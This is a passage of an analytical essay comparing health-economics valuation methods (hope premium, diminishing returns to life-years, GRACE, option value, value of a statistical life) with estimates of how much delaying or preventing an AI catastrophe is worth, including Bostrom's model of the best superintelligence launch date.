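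Economists call this preference the value of hope. In an abstract reprinted by The Value Initiative, Lakdawalla and colleagues argue that health services should either count hope as part of a treatment's value or accept a higher cost per QALY near the end of life. Accepting a higher cost would help every drug for dying patients, including one that reliably adds three months. Counting hope would help only treatments that offer some chance of long survival, so a reliable extension would get less credit relative to them.

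The sample was small, and only 47 of the patients had breast cancer and 20 had melanoma. The rest had other tumours and had to imagine themselves in one of the two scenarios. Later studies mostly found a weaker preference. *Should we consider including a value for 'hope'* (Peasgood, Mukuria and colleagues, 2022) describes a replication with 165 lung cancer and melanoma patients, over 60% of whom preferred the uncertain treatment. On average, they would give up a year of survival for the possibility of living longer. The 94 cancer doctors in the same study preferred to prescribe the certain treatment. In a survey of the general public, only 53% would give up some average survival for a chance of a good outcome.

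In *Quantifying Value of Hope*, Reed, Yang and colleagues asked 200 current and former cancer patients to make ten choices each between treatments that differed in the chance of surviving ten years, the average survival, the patient's health and the cost. Compared with no chance of ten-year survival, people valued a 5% chance at $5,975 and a 10% chance at $12,421. But they disliked a 20% chance, especially when average survival was two years.

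The reason is that average survival is fixed at two years. If 10% of patients live ten years, they account for one of the two years, and the other 90% can still live about 13 months each. If 20% live ten years, they account for the whole average, so the other 80% would have to die almost at once. People seem to like a small chance of long survival as long as they don't have to risk almost immediate death to get it.

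### Whether patients are paying for hope

Peasgood and colleagues consider the evidence for a hope premium weak. Patients in the 2012 study compared a sure 18 months with a gamble in which half of patients lived 13 months or less, 40% lived between 13 and 48 months, and 10% lived "48 months or more". People tend to overestimate small chances, and nobody could calculate the gamble's average survival because its best outcome had no upper limit. Some patients may also have chosen the gamble because they expected to regret turning it down, in which case its appeal would depend on the alternative.

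The benefit also depends on when it is measured. Most patients who take the gamble lose, and they and their families may suffer more than if they had known from the start how much time they had. A premium based on how patients feel before treatment leaves out that later disappointment.

*Cost-effectiveness, pharmaceutical pricing and the value flower* (Sandman, Henriksson and colleagues, 2026) imagines a treatment that works for 25 patients out of 100. Nobody knows which 25, so all 100 take it and have hope. Then someone invents a perfect test that identifies the 25. The other 75 avoid a useless treatment and the health service saves money, but if hope has value, their loss of hope counts against the test. Sandman and colleagues find this absurd, even if the test's benefits outweigh the loss. It seems less absurd to the 75, who do lose something when they learn that the treatment can't help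 them. But few people would pay a drug company extra for leaving patients uncertain. Peasgood and colleagues similarly warn that a premium for uncertainty would weaken the incentive to find out which patients benefit.

Sandman and colleagues also suggest that patients in these studies may value a cure rather than hope. Other surveys give this some support. *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment* reports that 24% of melanoma patients would accept a treatment with side effects for a 1% chance of longer survival. In an older survey it cites, 53% of cancer patients would accept an aggressive treatment for a 1% chance of a cure. The patients and treatments differed, so the gap may have other causes. Devlin and colleagues found no premium for cures, but their respondents were choosing for strangers.

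Even if the premium is real, it may be small for an actual drug. Peasgood and colleagues cite a comparison of the lung cancer drug nivolumab with older chemotherapy, in which counting hope added 0.04 QALYs, or about two weeks of full health.

### When each further year adds less

Diminishing marginal utility of life-years favours extensions. Economists often describe it with a power function, in which the value of living *T* more years is:

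*u*(*T*) = *T*<sup>1−*g*</sup> / (1 − *g*)

The number *g* sets how quickly the value of further years falls. If *g* is 0, the formula reduces to *T* and every year counts equally. If *g* is between 0 and 1, each further year adds value, but less than the year before.

Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues estimated the curve from two surveys of the Spanish public in *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, published in 2006 as *Towards a better QALY model*. In the first survey, 977 people considered 43 states of health, each lasting ten years, and gave the number of years in full health that would be just as good. In the second, 300 other people considered sequences that combined one of these states with periods in full health. The researchers then tested which formula, based on the first set of answers, best predicted the second. The best was a power of 0.65,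 which means a *g* of 0.35. It predicted the answers clearly better than plain counting did, and better than a curve that works like a constant discount rate.

The blog Healthcare Economist attributes a power of about 0.75 to the health economist Han Bleichrodt, which makes *g* about 0.25. Bostrom uses almost the same value, 0.26, for AI timing. Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto rejected plain counting in an earlier study that allowed for the way people distort probabilities. However, Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues also cite a study with even weaker assumptions that found considerable support for plain counting.

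In the largest survey, the results depended on the unit of time used in the questions. Craig, Rand and colleagues, in *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality*, gave 5,367 people 30 to 40 choices between a longer life with health problems and a shorter one without them. The best-fitting power was 0.415 overall, but it was 0.403 when the questions gave lifespans in days, 0.541 in months and 0.654 in years. The figure for years is almost exactly the Spanish one. Converting a lifespan from days into years doesn't change its value, so part of the curve must come from how people read numbers.

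To see what the curve does, take a cancer patient with one year left. A drug would add six months, and a cure would let her live 20 years from now, which is 19 more than she would otherwise have. Ignoring quality of life:

| *g* | Value of the drug's six months | Value of the cure's 19 years | Relative value of the drug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (plain counting) | 0.50 | 19.0 | 1/38 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 11.3 | 1/24 |
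| 0.35 | 0.46 | 9.2 | 1/20 |
| 0.585 (Craig and colleagues' overall estimate) | 0.44 | 5.9 | 1/13 |

The six months keep nearly all their value, while the cure loses between 40% and 70% of its value because most of the years it adds come late.

The effect is strongest for patients with almost no time left. For a patient who would otherwise die today, an extension of *d* years is worth (*d*/*L*)<sup>1−*g*</sup> as much as a cure that gives her *L* years. When *g* is 0.35, six months are worth 1/11 as much as 20 years, compared with 1/40 if every year counts equally.

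These results depend on counting years from today. Suppose instead that the curve applies to the patient's whole life, and that she is 60 with one year left. The drug then takes her from 61 to 61½, and the cure takes her to 80. The curve is nearly straight at those ages. With the same *g* of 0.35, the drug is worth 1/36 as much as the cure, almost the same as if we simply counted years. The surveys asked about future years, so counting from today is consistent with their estimates. But someone who thinks that the value of years diminishes over a whole life can't use those estimates.

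Discounting raises a similar problem. With a discount rate of 3.5% a year and no curve, the drug is worth about 1/28 as much as the cure. Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues point out that the curve's power may reflect impatience and attitudes to risk as well as diminishing value. An analyst who applies both a discount rate and the curve may therefore count the same preference for early years twice.

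### Severity and risk in GRACE

Lakdawalla and Phelps (2021), in *A guide to extending and implementing generalized risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness (GRACE)*, build diminishing returns to quality of life, but not to length of life, into cost-effectiveness analysis. Suppose the value of a health state is the square root of its quality weight. Raising a very ill patient's weight from 0.2 to 0.3 then adds 0.10 to the value of each year, while raising a fairly healthy patient's weight from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.05.

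For someone with no permanent disability before the illness, the GRACE threshold is:

*K* × *ω* × *R*

*K* is the ordinary threshold. *ω* is the percentage by which well-being rises when a healthy person's quality of life rises by 1%, and *R* is a multiplier that grows with the severity of the untreated disease. In the square-root case, *ω* is 0.5 and *R* is 1/√(1 − *ℓ*), where *ℓ* is the share of quality of life that the disease takes away. If the ordinary threshold is $150,000, GRACE gives these limits:

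| Quality of life lost without treatment | *R* | GRACE threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| almost none | 1 | $75,000 |
| 50% | 1.41 | $106,000 |
| 75% | 2 | $150,000 |
| 90% | 3.15 | $236,000 |

The limit falls for mild diseases and rises for the most severe ones. *Measuring the Budget Impact of Nondiscriminatory Cost-Effectiveness* describes the same pattern in the prices that GRACE would justify. It presents GRACE as a way around a US law that stops Medicare from using evidence in ways that put a lower value on extending the lives of elderly, disabled or terminally ill people.

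*R* has no effect on the value of added life, though it looks like another severity weight. Lakdawalla and Phelps put survival and quality of life on one scale by converting added survival into an equivalent gain in quality, and the conversion rate contains *R* as a divisor. *R* cancels when they multiply by the threshold, which leaves the ordinary threshold multiplied by the value of the patient's future health state relative to full health.

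In the square-root case, a year at a quality weight of 0.7 counts as 0.84 of a healthy year, and a year at 0.8 counts as 0.89. The end-of-life drug that added four months at 0.7 was worth 1/69 as much as a cure that added 20 years at 0.8, and under GRACE it is worth about 1/64 as much. The change is small because GRACE narrows the gap in quality between the two kinds of added time but not the gap in length. If severity is a reason to value a few extra months more highly, GRACE doesn't account for it. Treatments that relieve very bad symptoms gain the most under GRACE.

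GRACE also adjusts for the spread of results among patients. A wide spread lowers a treatment's value, while a long tail of unusually good results raises it, so the method can account for both caution and something like hope. It requires estimates of how people feel about risks to their quality of life, but few exist. Healthcare Economist describes one attempt to produce them, by Mulligan and colleagues in 2023. They asked people to choose between a certain quality of life and a risky one, and varied the certain one to find where each person switched.

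### Why the two bodies of evidence seem to conflict

If each further year adds less value, patients should avoid the gambles that Lakdawalla's patients liked. The breast cancer gamble left some details open, but suppose that half of patients live 6 months, 40% live 22.5 months and 10% live five years. The average is 18 months, the same as the sure option. With *g* at 0.35, the comparison in months is:

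0.5 × 6<sup>0.65</sup> + 0.4 × 22.5<sup>0.65</sup> + 0.1 × 60<sup>0.65</sup> ≈ 6.06 ≈ 16<sup>0.65</sup>

The gamble is worth only as much as a sure 16 months, so the patient should take the 18.

Two of Peasgood and colleagues' criticisms explain how she could still choose the gamble. If she treats the 10% chance of five years as a 20% chance, the gamble becomes worth about 20 sure months. If she judges the odds correctly but takes "48 months or more" to mean that the lucky patients will live another 20 years, it becomes worth about 25 sure months. Either mistake is enough to reverse her choice, even though she values each further year less than the one before.

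Supporters of hope can explain the curve just as easily. In the Spanish surveys, members of the general public traded time against health without any gambling. Their answers may show that people are impatient, and an impatient person can still enjoy a gamble. Supporters also argue that normally cautious people take risks when they have little to lose. If so, estimates from the general public don't apply to dying patients.

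Reed and colleagues' results are harder to explain away, because their survey specified long-term survival as ten years. With *g* at 0.35 and average survival of two years, patients should refuse even the 5% chance of living that long, but respondents were willing to pay for it. They may have overestimated the small chances, which would also fit their dislike of the 20% chance. Or they may really value a little hope, as long as they don't have to give up the months they are counting on.

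This doesn't need to be settled when the choice is between a sure extension and a sure cure. Neither is a gamble, so the premium for hope doesn't apply and only the curve matters. When the cure might fail, the two effects work in opposite directions. The evidence for the curve comes from far more people than the evidence for the premium, but the size of *g* is still so uncertain that the relative value of the drug in the example could reasonably be anywhere from about 1/24 to 1/13.

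### Staying alive for the next drug

Peasgood and colleagues suspect that some patients who choose the gamble are thinking of treatments that don't exist yet. A patient who lives beyond 48 months might still be alive when somebody finds a cure. Economists call the benefit of surviving until a better treatment arrives "real option value", and it can be large even for a patient who dislikes risk.

Chronic myeloid leukaemia is a real example. Patients used to survive three to five years after diagnosis. Imatinib, the first of a new class of drugs, arrived in 2001 and kept many of them alive much longer. Dasatinib followed in June 2006 for patients whose leukaemia no longer responded to imatinib. In long-term follow-up, 78% of those who took it were alive five years later. Without imatinib, some of these patients would have died before 2006, so part of their benefit from dasatinib was due to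 imatinib.

Sanchez, Penrod and colleagues (2012), in *The Option Value of Innovative Treatments*, estimated the value of this kind of benefit. They used records of 9,760 Americans diagnosed between 2000 and 2008 to measure how survival had improved, then projected the trend to 2055. For a typical patient, aged 62, the new drugs added 8.73 years of life. Future medical progress added another 0.76 years, or about 9%, which the researchers valued at $63,000. Expected progress against the leukaemia accounted for 96% of this additional gain, and progress against other causes of death accounted for the rest.

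The basic formula is simple:

option value = chance that the new treatment arrives in the added time × gain from the new treatment

If the better treatment is certain to arrive but the patient may not live to see it, her chance of surviving until then replaces the first term. Sanchez and colleagues imagine a drug that keeps half of patients alive for an extra year, after which a new treatment gives the survivors four more months. The drug's option value is half of four months, or two months.

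The patient with one year left can take a drug that adds six months. If there is a 5% chance that a cure arrives during those six months and lets her live until 20 years from now, the cure would give her 18.5 years beyond the extension. This option is worth 0.05 × 18.5, or about 0.93 years, almost twice as much as the six months. If every added year counts equally, the total of 1.43 years is worth 1/13 as much as being cured today, while the six months alone are worth 1/38 as much. Only a cure that arrives during the added months counts, because she would live to see an earlier one without the drug.

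Option value adds much more to the extension than to the cure. A patient who is cured today no longer needs a better treatment for the same disease, and Sanchez and colleagues found that progress against other diseases added only 0.02 to 0.04 years. Option value therefore changes the ratio, which NICE's severity weights can't do. The formula also covers other kinds of progress during a delay, such as AI safety research.

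### Objections to counting the option

The most obvious weakness is the forecast. If the chance of a cure in the example is 1% rather than 5%, the drug's relative value falls from 1/13 to 1/28. Sanchez and colleagues had good national records, but only for nine years, and their estimate ranged from 0.36 to 1.16 years depending on the forecast. Only about 20% of the option value arose in the first seven years after diagnosis, and after that they had to assume how long patients would live. Bristol-Myers Squibb, which sells dasatinib, paid for the study and employed one of the researchers. Sanchez and colleagues may still have been too cautious, since they note that several possible cures under investigation might arrive sooner than the trend implied.

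Sandman and colleagues show how a health service could pay twice for the same benefit. Ten years at a quality weight of 0.25 and five years at 0.5 both give 2.5 QALYs. Suppose there is a 50% chance that, after five years, a new treatment raises the weight from 0.25 to 0.75. The longer life is then worth 3.75 QALYs on average. At £30,000 per QALY, counting the extra 1.25 would let the maker of the life-prolonging drug charge £37,500 more today. If the new treatment arrives, it adds 2.5 QALYs, and its maker can charge £75,000 for them.

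This is a good reason not to add option value to a drug's price, but the patient's gain is still real. A person deciding whether to take the life-prolonging drug should count the chance of living to see a better one, but a health service also has to subtract the better drug's cost. If it pays the full threshold price, other patients may lose as much health as this patient gains, or more if producing an extra QALY costs the NHS only £13,000. *Introducing an Expanded Value Framework in Health Technology Assessment of Vaccines* notes that counting option value for ipilimumab, a melanoma drug, may raise long-term costs as well as QALYs.

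Option value also overlaps with hope. If patients prefer a gamble partly because long survivors might benefit from future cures, adding both a premium for hope and an option value counts those cures twice. Peasgood and colleagues suggest telling survey respondents to rule out future treatments, as Shah and colleagues did.

Sandman and colleagues' last objection is that the option would benefit some patients at the expense of others. Drugs that lengthen life would gain value, while drugs that only relieve pain or disability would gain little or none, so companies would have less reason to develop them. Patients who lose care to pay for a life-prolonging drug may also have life-threatening diseases, and might have lived to see a better treatment. A health service that counts this chance for the people who get the drug also has to count it for the patients who lose care.

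## Calculations that put a price on AI delay

Several people have tried to value a delay of AI catastrophe, or work that might prevent one, without using the medical rules. Some count the years of life at stake and others count deaths. Prevention looks valuable by either measure, but the relative credit for a pure delay can be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on which measure is used.

### The price of one day

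The simplest of these calculations comes from an anonymous post on an internet forum. It values a one-day delay of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work:

1. GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the most cost-effective charities, could save about 30,000 lives with another $300 million. That is $10,000 per life, or very roughly $0.50 per day of life.
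2. If there are 10 billion people and a 10% chance that AGI kills them all, a one-day delay gains an average of 1 billion days of life.
3. At $0.50 each, those days are worth about $0.5 billion.

The first step relies on GiveWell (2022), which very roughly estimated that $300 million of unfunded opportunities could save more than 30,000 lives, or about $10,000 per life. At $0.50 a day, $10,000 buys about 55 years of life. That is a little low, because most of the people saved are young children. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, estimates that a child who dies of malaria in Kenya loses 68 years of life on average, though it warns that the children a programme saves may be sicker than average. With 68 years, a day costs about $0.40.

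The 10% in the second step is the total chance that AGI kills everyone, though one reader mistook it for a daily risk. The delay postpones that single risk by a day, so this is the earlier formula for pure delay, *N* × *p* × *d*, with *d* equal to one day. The population of 10 billion is a generous rounding of 8.3 billion.

GiveWell's figures have also changed. *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, gives average costs of $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved for the four programmes it recommends. At 68 years per life, a day of life costs between $0.14 and $0.22. With 8.3 billion people, a one-day delay is worth about $120 million to $180 million, roughly a third of the original price.

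Part of that drop arises because the new figures are averages for grants GiveWell has already made, while the $10,000 was for the next opportunities on its list, which were less cost-effective. Somebody deciding where to send another $100 million needs the second kind of figure. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* has the same limitation, since it reports $427 million directed to charities and about 86,000 lives saved, an average of roughly $5,000 per life. The true cost per life was lower, because the $427 million includes grants that weren't mainly meant to prevent deaths, while the 86,000 excludes the results of those grants.

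GiveWell doesn't value lives by the day either. GiveWell (2025) gives a weight of 84 to saving a newborn, 134 to saving a five-year-old and 86 to saving a 40-year-old, although the newborn has the most years ahead. It also gives a weight of 2.3 to preventing the loss of one healthy year to disability, based on the value per remaining year for people aged ten and over. That weight suits the AI calculation better, since most people alive are older than ten. Suppose a programme saves children aged one to four, who have a weight of 127, for $4,500 each. At that rate a healthy year costs about $81, or $0.22 a day. Dividing the $4,500 by 68 years of life gives $0.18 a day, so using GiveWell's weights makes little difference.

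### What the price means

The most useful reply to the post was that $0.50 is the cost of a day of life at the best available charities, not its value. GiveWell's price is low because some cheap ways to save children are still unfunded. People in rich countries would pay far more to live another day. At the top of NICE's standard range, £35,000 per QALY, a day in full health is worth £96.

The $0.5 billion is therefore the most that a donor should pay for a day's delay. Beyond that, the money would do more good at GiveWell's charities. According to the same reply, nobody is selling days of delay at that price. Some ways of delaying AGI may be much cheaper, but most of them cannot absorb large sums. And if there were many chances to buy a day for $0.5 billion, they would compete for the same charitable money, and donors would run out of money before they ran out of good projects. The minimum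 standard for funding a project would then rise, and so would the price.

Another reader found an apparent paradox. Suppose that the population stays at 10 billion and that people always have 50 years left on average. Extinction would then take away 500 billion life-years whether it happened today or in a century, so delay seems to gain nothing.

The paradox comes from counting only what the catastrophe takes away and leaving out the trillion life-years that people live during a century's delay. On a person-affecting view, it fails because nearly everyone alive today will have died of something else within a century, so for them a delay that long is almost as good as prevention.

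A critic also objected that the post ignored discounting. If AGI is 30 years away, so is the extra day, and discounting would reduce its value. But the years that prevention saves are at least as far off, so discounting wouldn't lower the value of delay relative to prevention.

### Counting only the years after extinction

Another informal estimate, from April 2026, gives the number of years of life an AI safety researcher saves. It values delay only implicitly, because it counts years as saved by prevention only if they come after the date when extinction would have happened.

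In the cautious version, 8.3 billion people each have 40 years left to live, and extinction comes in 30 years. Preventing it would save the last ten years of each life, or 83 billion life-years. Twenty years of work by 10,000 researchers has a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1%. The expected gain is 8.3 million life-years, or about 40 per researcher per year.

The central version assumes that people would otherwise live another 60 years and that extinction comes in ten. It also assumes that 2,500 researchers working for five years have a 50% chance of cutting the risk by 5%. With some population growth, each researcher saves a million life-years in expectation per year of work. The inputs are guesses, as the gap between the estimates of 40 and a million life-years suggests.

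If extinction in the cautious version comes in year 31 instead of year 30, preventing it saves only nine years per person, or 74.7 billion life-years. People live the other 8.3 billion life-years before the catastrophe, so a one-year delay is worth that much if extinction is otherwise certain.

The relative credit is 8.3/83, or 1/10. It was 1/40 in the first example because that catastrophe was imminent and people would have lost all 40 years of remaining life. If the catastrophe is due in *T* years, the credit for a delay of *d* years is *d*/(*L* − *T*), so the credit grows as the expected date moves further away.

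By this calculation, delay compares very well with research. In the cautious version, postponing certain extinction by about nine hours gains as many life-years as 10,000 researchers do in 20 years. In the central version, the research gains about 12.5 billion life-years, somewhat more than a one-year delay does.

The 1/10 is too high because people don't all have 40 years left. Suppose their remaining lifespans are spread evenly between 0 and 80 years, so the average is still 40. After 30 years, three-eighths of them have died and can't benefit from a delay, while the youngest still have up to 50 years to lose. A one-year delay then adds about 5.1 billion life-years, while prevention adds about 130 billion, so the credit for the delay is 1/25.

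### Counting lives

Governments often count lives instead. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life (VSL). They estimate it from surveys, what people pay for safety products, or the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs.

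Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the VSL to a package of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package would save an expected 181,500 Americans.

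Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost.

Shulman and Thornley repeat the calculation in a footnote using life-years, valued at $100,000 per QALY, and the benefit falls to $412 billion. At $50,000 per QALY, a figure that American researchers often cite, the benefit would be $206 billion and the package as a whole would fail the cost-benefit test. They reject that figure as out of date, and think many of the individual measures would pass anyway.

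In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) does a similar calculation for AI alone. With a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per head. Spread over two decades, this amount would justify spending 5% of GDP a year. Jones then allows for uncertainty about the risk and about whether spending would reduce it. Across 10 million simulations, the best level of spending averages 8% of GDP, but in a third of them it is zero. These results exclude the value of future generations.

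Neither calculation was designed to value a pure delay. Jones suggests that slowing down might reduce the risk, but the model includes only the benefit of that reduction. Jones's figures still imply some value for delay. At $10 million, a life is worth about 180 times a year's consumption. If the risk is ten years away, a 40-year-old will have only about 30 years left by then, and Jones lowers the multiple to 120. On those figures, a ten-year delay is worth about a third as much as prevention.

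A plain count of deaths has no such adjustment, so a pure delay is worth almost nothing. Its value isn't quite zero for people alive today, because some of them will die of other causes before the catastrophe. This is an odd benefit, since those people die either way. Shulman and Thornley project that 6.45% of living Americans will die of other causes within ten years, which would give a one-year delay a credit of about 1/150.

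Discounting restores some credit for delay. At 3% a year, a death next year counts for 2.9% less than a death now, which gives a one-year delay a credit of 1/34. At 7% the credit is 1/15. But the credit would be the same whether the victims were all 20 or all 90, so it doesn't measure the value of the year they gain.

### The value of a year

For patients with very little time left, Kniesner and Viscusi (2024), in *A Tale of the Tails*, recommend the value of a statistical life-year (VSLY). If *r* is the discount rate and *L* is the number of years a person has left, the formula is:

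VSLY = *r* × VSL / (1 − (1 + *r*)<sup>−*L*</sup>)

With a value of a statistical life of $12 million, a discount rate of 3% and 40 years left, a one-year extension is worth about $519,000. That is 1/23 as much as a whole life, compared with 1/40 without discounting. Kniesner and Viscusi's average, from studies of workers' pay, is almost the same at $516,000 per year of life.

Workers' choices fit neither a rule that counts all lives equally nor one that counts all years equally. In Kniesner and Viscusi's estimates, the VSL is $6.1 million at age 18, although 18-year-olds have the most years to lose. It peaks at $14.3 million at 46 and falls to $9.4 million at 62. The value of a single year peaks later, at 54. The VSL rises and falls much as income does over a working life, so the pattern may partly reflect what people can afford.

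Delay looks most valuable in calculations that consider one year's risk in isolation. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an earlier estimate, starts with 7.6 billion people who have 32.5 years left on average, or 247 billion life-years. It assumes a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction this year and a project that lowers that risk by 1% for $1 billion. The average cost is about $9,200 per life-year, which is less cost-effective than the best global health charities but more cost-effective than a lot of health spending in rich countries.

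That estimate counts all the remaining years of life of everyone who survives the year. This is correct if the project removes the year's risk permanently. If the project only postponed the risk by a year, the same calculation would still count 32.5 years for each survivor, although each had gained only one.

For an imminent catastrophe and people with 40 years left, the methods give:

| What the calculation counts | Credit for a one-year pure delay |
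| --- | --- |
| Deaths, whenever they happen | almost 0 |
| Deaths, discounted at 3% | 1/34 |
| Life-years | 1/40 |
| Life-years, discounted at 3% | 1/23 |
| This year's deaths only | 1 |

An analyst could easily end up in the last row by accident, because VSL studies measure the risk of dying in a given year. A worker who avoids a fatal accident this year can normally expect to live for decades more, but people who survive the year only because the catastrophe has been delayed until next year can't. Multiplying their number by the full VSL therefore greatly overstates the benefit of the delay.

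### The argument over air pollution

American officials have already had this argument about air pollution. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed Clear Skies, a plan to cut emissions from power plants. Many of the people it would save were over 65 and had relatively few years to gain. John Graham, the White House official who oversaw such assessments, argued that a rule that adds ten years to people's lives may deserve priority over one that adds a single year.

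The EPA had traditionally valued all lives equally. According to Reason (2003), its new analysis valued the life of a person over 70 at $2.3 million and that of a younger person at $3.7 million. Critics called this the "senior death discount". The Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger* reports that the Clear Skies analysis also included a measure that gave each remaining year of life a higher value for people over 65, because they had so few left. Supporters of NICE's end-of-life rule later made much the same argument.

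The EPA's standard analysis had put the plan's benefits at $93 billion, and an alternative that included the discount put them at $11 billion. The discount can't explain most of that gap, since taking 37% off $93 billion would leave about $59 billion even if everyone saved had been over 70. But people were angry about the discount. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors* calls it a "cynical tool" for shrinking the apparent benefits of regulation, and records that the EPA's head, Christine Todd Whitman, abandoned it on 7 May 2003.

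Kniesner and Viscusi still favour using the same VSL at every age in most cases, and keep the VSLY for very short extensions of life. The dispute has since lost much of its practical importance at the EPA. Feldscher (2026) reports in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the agency decided in January 2026 to stop putting a money value on health benefits when it sets limits on air pollution.

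When the EPA counted lives equally, it gave a postponed death the same value whether the person gained one year or 40. Applied to AI, that convention would treat a one-year delay as if it saved everybody. The senior discount was defeated because people were angry that the government valued the old less than the young. That objection to counting years is weaker for AI because delay and prevention would benefit the same population, though counting years would still mean that most of the value of prevention goes to the young.

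### Benefits that also arrive later

The one-day price and the April 2026 estimate both omit what people lose if a delay also postpones beneficial AI. The forum writer mentions this loss but calls it negligible compared with the risk of dying, arguing that AGI would have to be extremely powerful and extremely well aligned with human interests to double the value of people's lives.

It wouldn't have to double it. With a 10% risk, a one-day delay gives each person a 10% chance of gaining a day of life and a 90% chance of spending a day without AI's benefits. If those benefits would make each day better by a fraction *b*, the delay is worth this many days per person:

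0.1 − 0.9 × *b*

The $0.5 billion falls to zero when *b* is 1/9, meaning that successful AI makes life about 11% better. With any larger improvement, the delay would do more harm than good. Doubling the value of life is the break-even point only if the risk is 50%.

Once these benefits count, the relative credit depends on the risk, so people who disagree about the risk will also disagree about how delay compares with prevention. The formula also covers only better lives, while Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery is about longer ones.

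## Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery

In Bostrom's surgery comparison, the patient has advanced heart disease. Without surgery, she can expect to live several more months, and her risk of a fatal heart attack keeps growing. Surgery might kill her during the operation, but it could also give her many more years in better health.

Bostrom thinks humanity is in a similar position. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might cure ageing and disease. He therefore rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, where anyone who refuses to play stays safe. He thinks superintelligence could either kill people or cure them, and that a delay would postpone both outcomes.

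### The 97% threshold

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, which is roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that if superintelligence is launched successfully, everyone will face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, for the rest of their lives, and so live about 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

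Launching now is better than never launching, in terms of life expectancy, if the risk *x* satisfies:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The break-even risk is higher still if success also makes life better, and much lower if success extends life only modestly:

| Life expectancy after success | Life no better than now | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
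| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

These figures also assume that everyone gets the treatment. One reader suggested that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires might get it. In that case, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, and the break-even risk would be close to zero.

### The best launch date

Developers can also wait while safety research makes a launch less dangerous. Bostrom models this by assuming that people die at a constant rate *m*<sub>0</sub> before the launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> after a successful one. These rates are 1/40 and 1/1,400 a year. The risk of a failed launch starts at *p* and shrinks at a continuous rate *r*. If it falls by 5% of its current value every year, *r* is −ln(0.95), or about 0.0513. Launching after *t* years gives a life expectancy of:

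*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>) / *m*<sub>0</sub> + *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup> × (1 − *p* × *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>) / *m*<sub>1</sub>

The first term counts the years that people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see it by the chance that it succeeds and by 1,400 years. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the remaining risk has fallen to:

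(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

The time it takes to get there is:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln(*p* × (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>))

If the risk is already below that level, the best date is today.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. It is then best to launch after about 8.8 years, when the risk is about 32%. Waiting that long gives a life expectancy of 774 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch, even though about a fifth of people die of other causes during the wait. Waiting 30 years would cut the risk to 11%, but more than half of people would die before the launch, and life expectancy would drop to about 611 years.

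After 8.8 years, the gains and losses from waiting longer balance. Another year would add about 22.9 years of life expectancy by making the launch safer, plus the year itself. It would also subtract about 23.9 years, because some people would die before the launch.

The starting risk changes how long people should wait, but not the risk they should accept when they launch. If the risk starts at 80%, they should wait about 18 years and then launch at the same 32%.

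The optimal wait in the model is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace, because slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify a delay, and fast progress soon leaves little risk to remove. With a starting risk of 50%, the best time to launch is immediately if the risk falls by 1% a year, after 9.4 years if it falls by 10%, and after 1.7 years if it falls by 90%.

Binder (2021) had built a simpler model of the same choice in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found, as is the case here, that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger risks.

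Bostrom's model assumes a constant death rate, which overstates the loss of life from short delays. In the model, about 200 million of the world's 8.2 billion people would die in the first year. The real number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), because the world's population is fairly young and most deaths are still decades away. With a realistic death rate, the best wait would be longer.

### When waiting makes nothing safer

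Setting *r* to zero turns the wait into a pure delay, and the formula simplifies to:

*E*(*t*) = 40 + *e*<sup>−*t*/40</sup> × ((1 − *p*) × 1,400 − 40)

The part in the outer brackets is what people gain by launching now instead of never. Waiting only shrinks this gain toward zero, so every delay makes people worse off if the gain is positive. If it is negative, every delay helps, and a longer one helps more. A pure delay therefore adds expected life-years only if the risk is above 97%, the same break-even point as before.

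At a 10% risk, a one-year pure delay lowers life expectancy by about 30 years. Around 2.5% of people die during the year, and each of them loses a 90% chance of living another 1,400 years. This is an average loss of about 31 years per person, and the delay adds back one year. For 8.2 billion people, the net loss is about 247 billion life-years. The same delay at the same risk gained 0.82 billion life-years when the calculation ignored AI's benefits.

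At the real death rate, the loss would be about 8.5 years per person, and a one-year delay would break even at a risk of about 91%, which is still far above the risk at which most people would start to worry.

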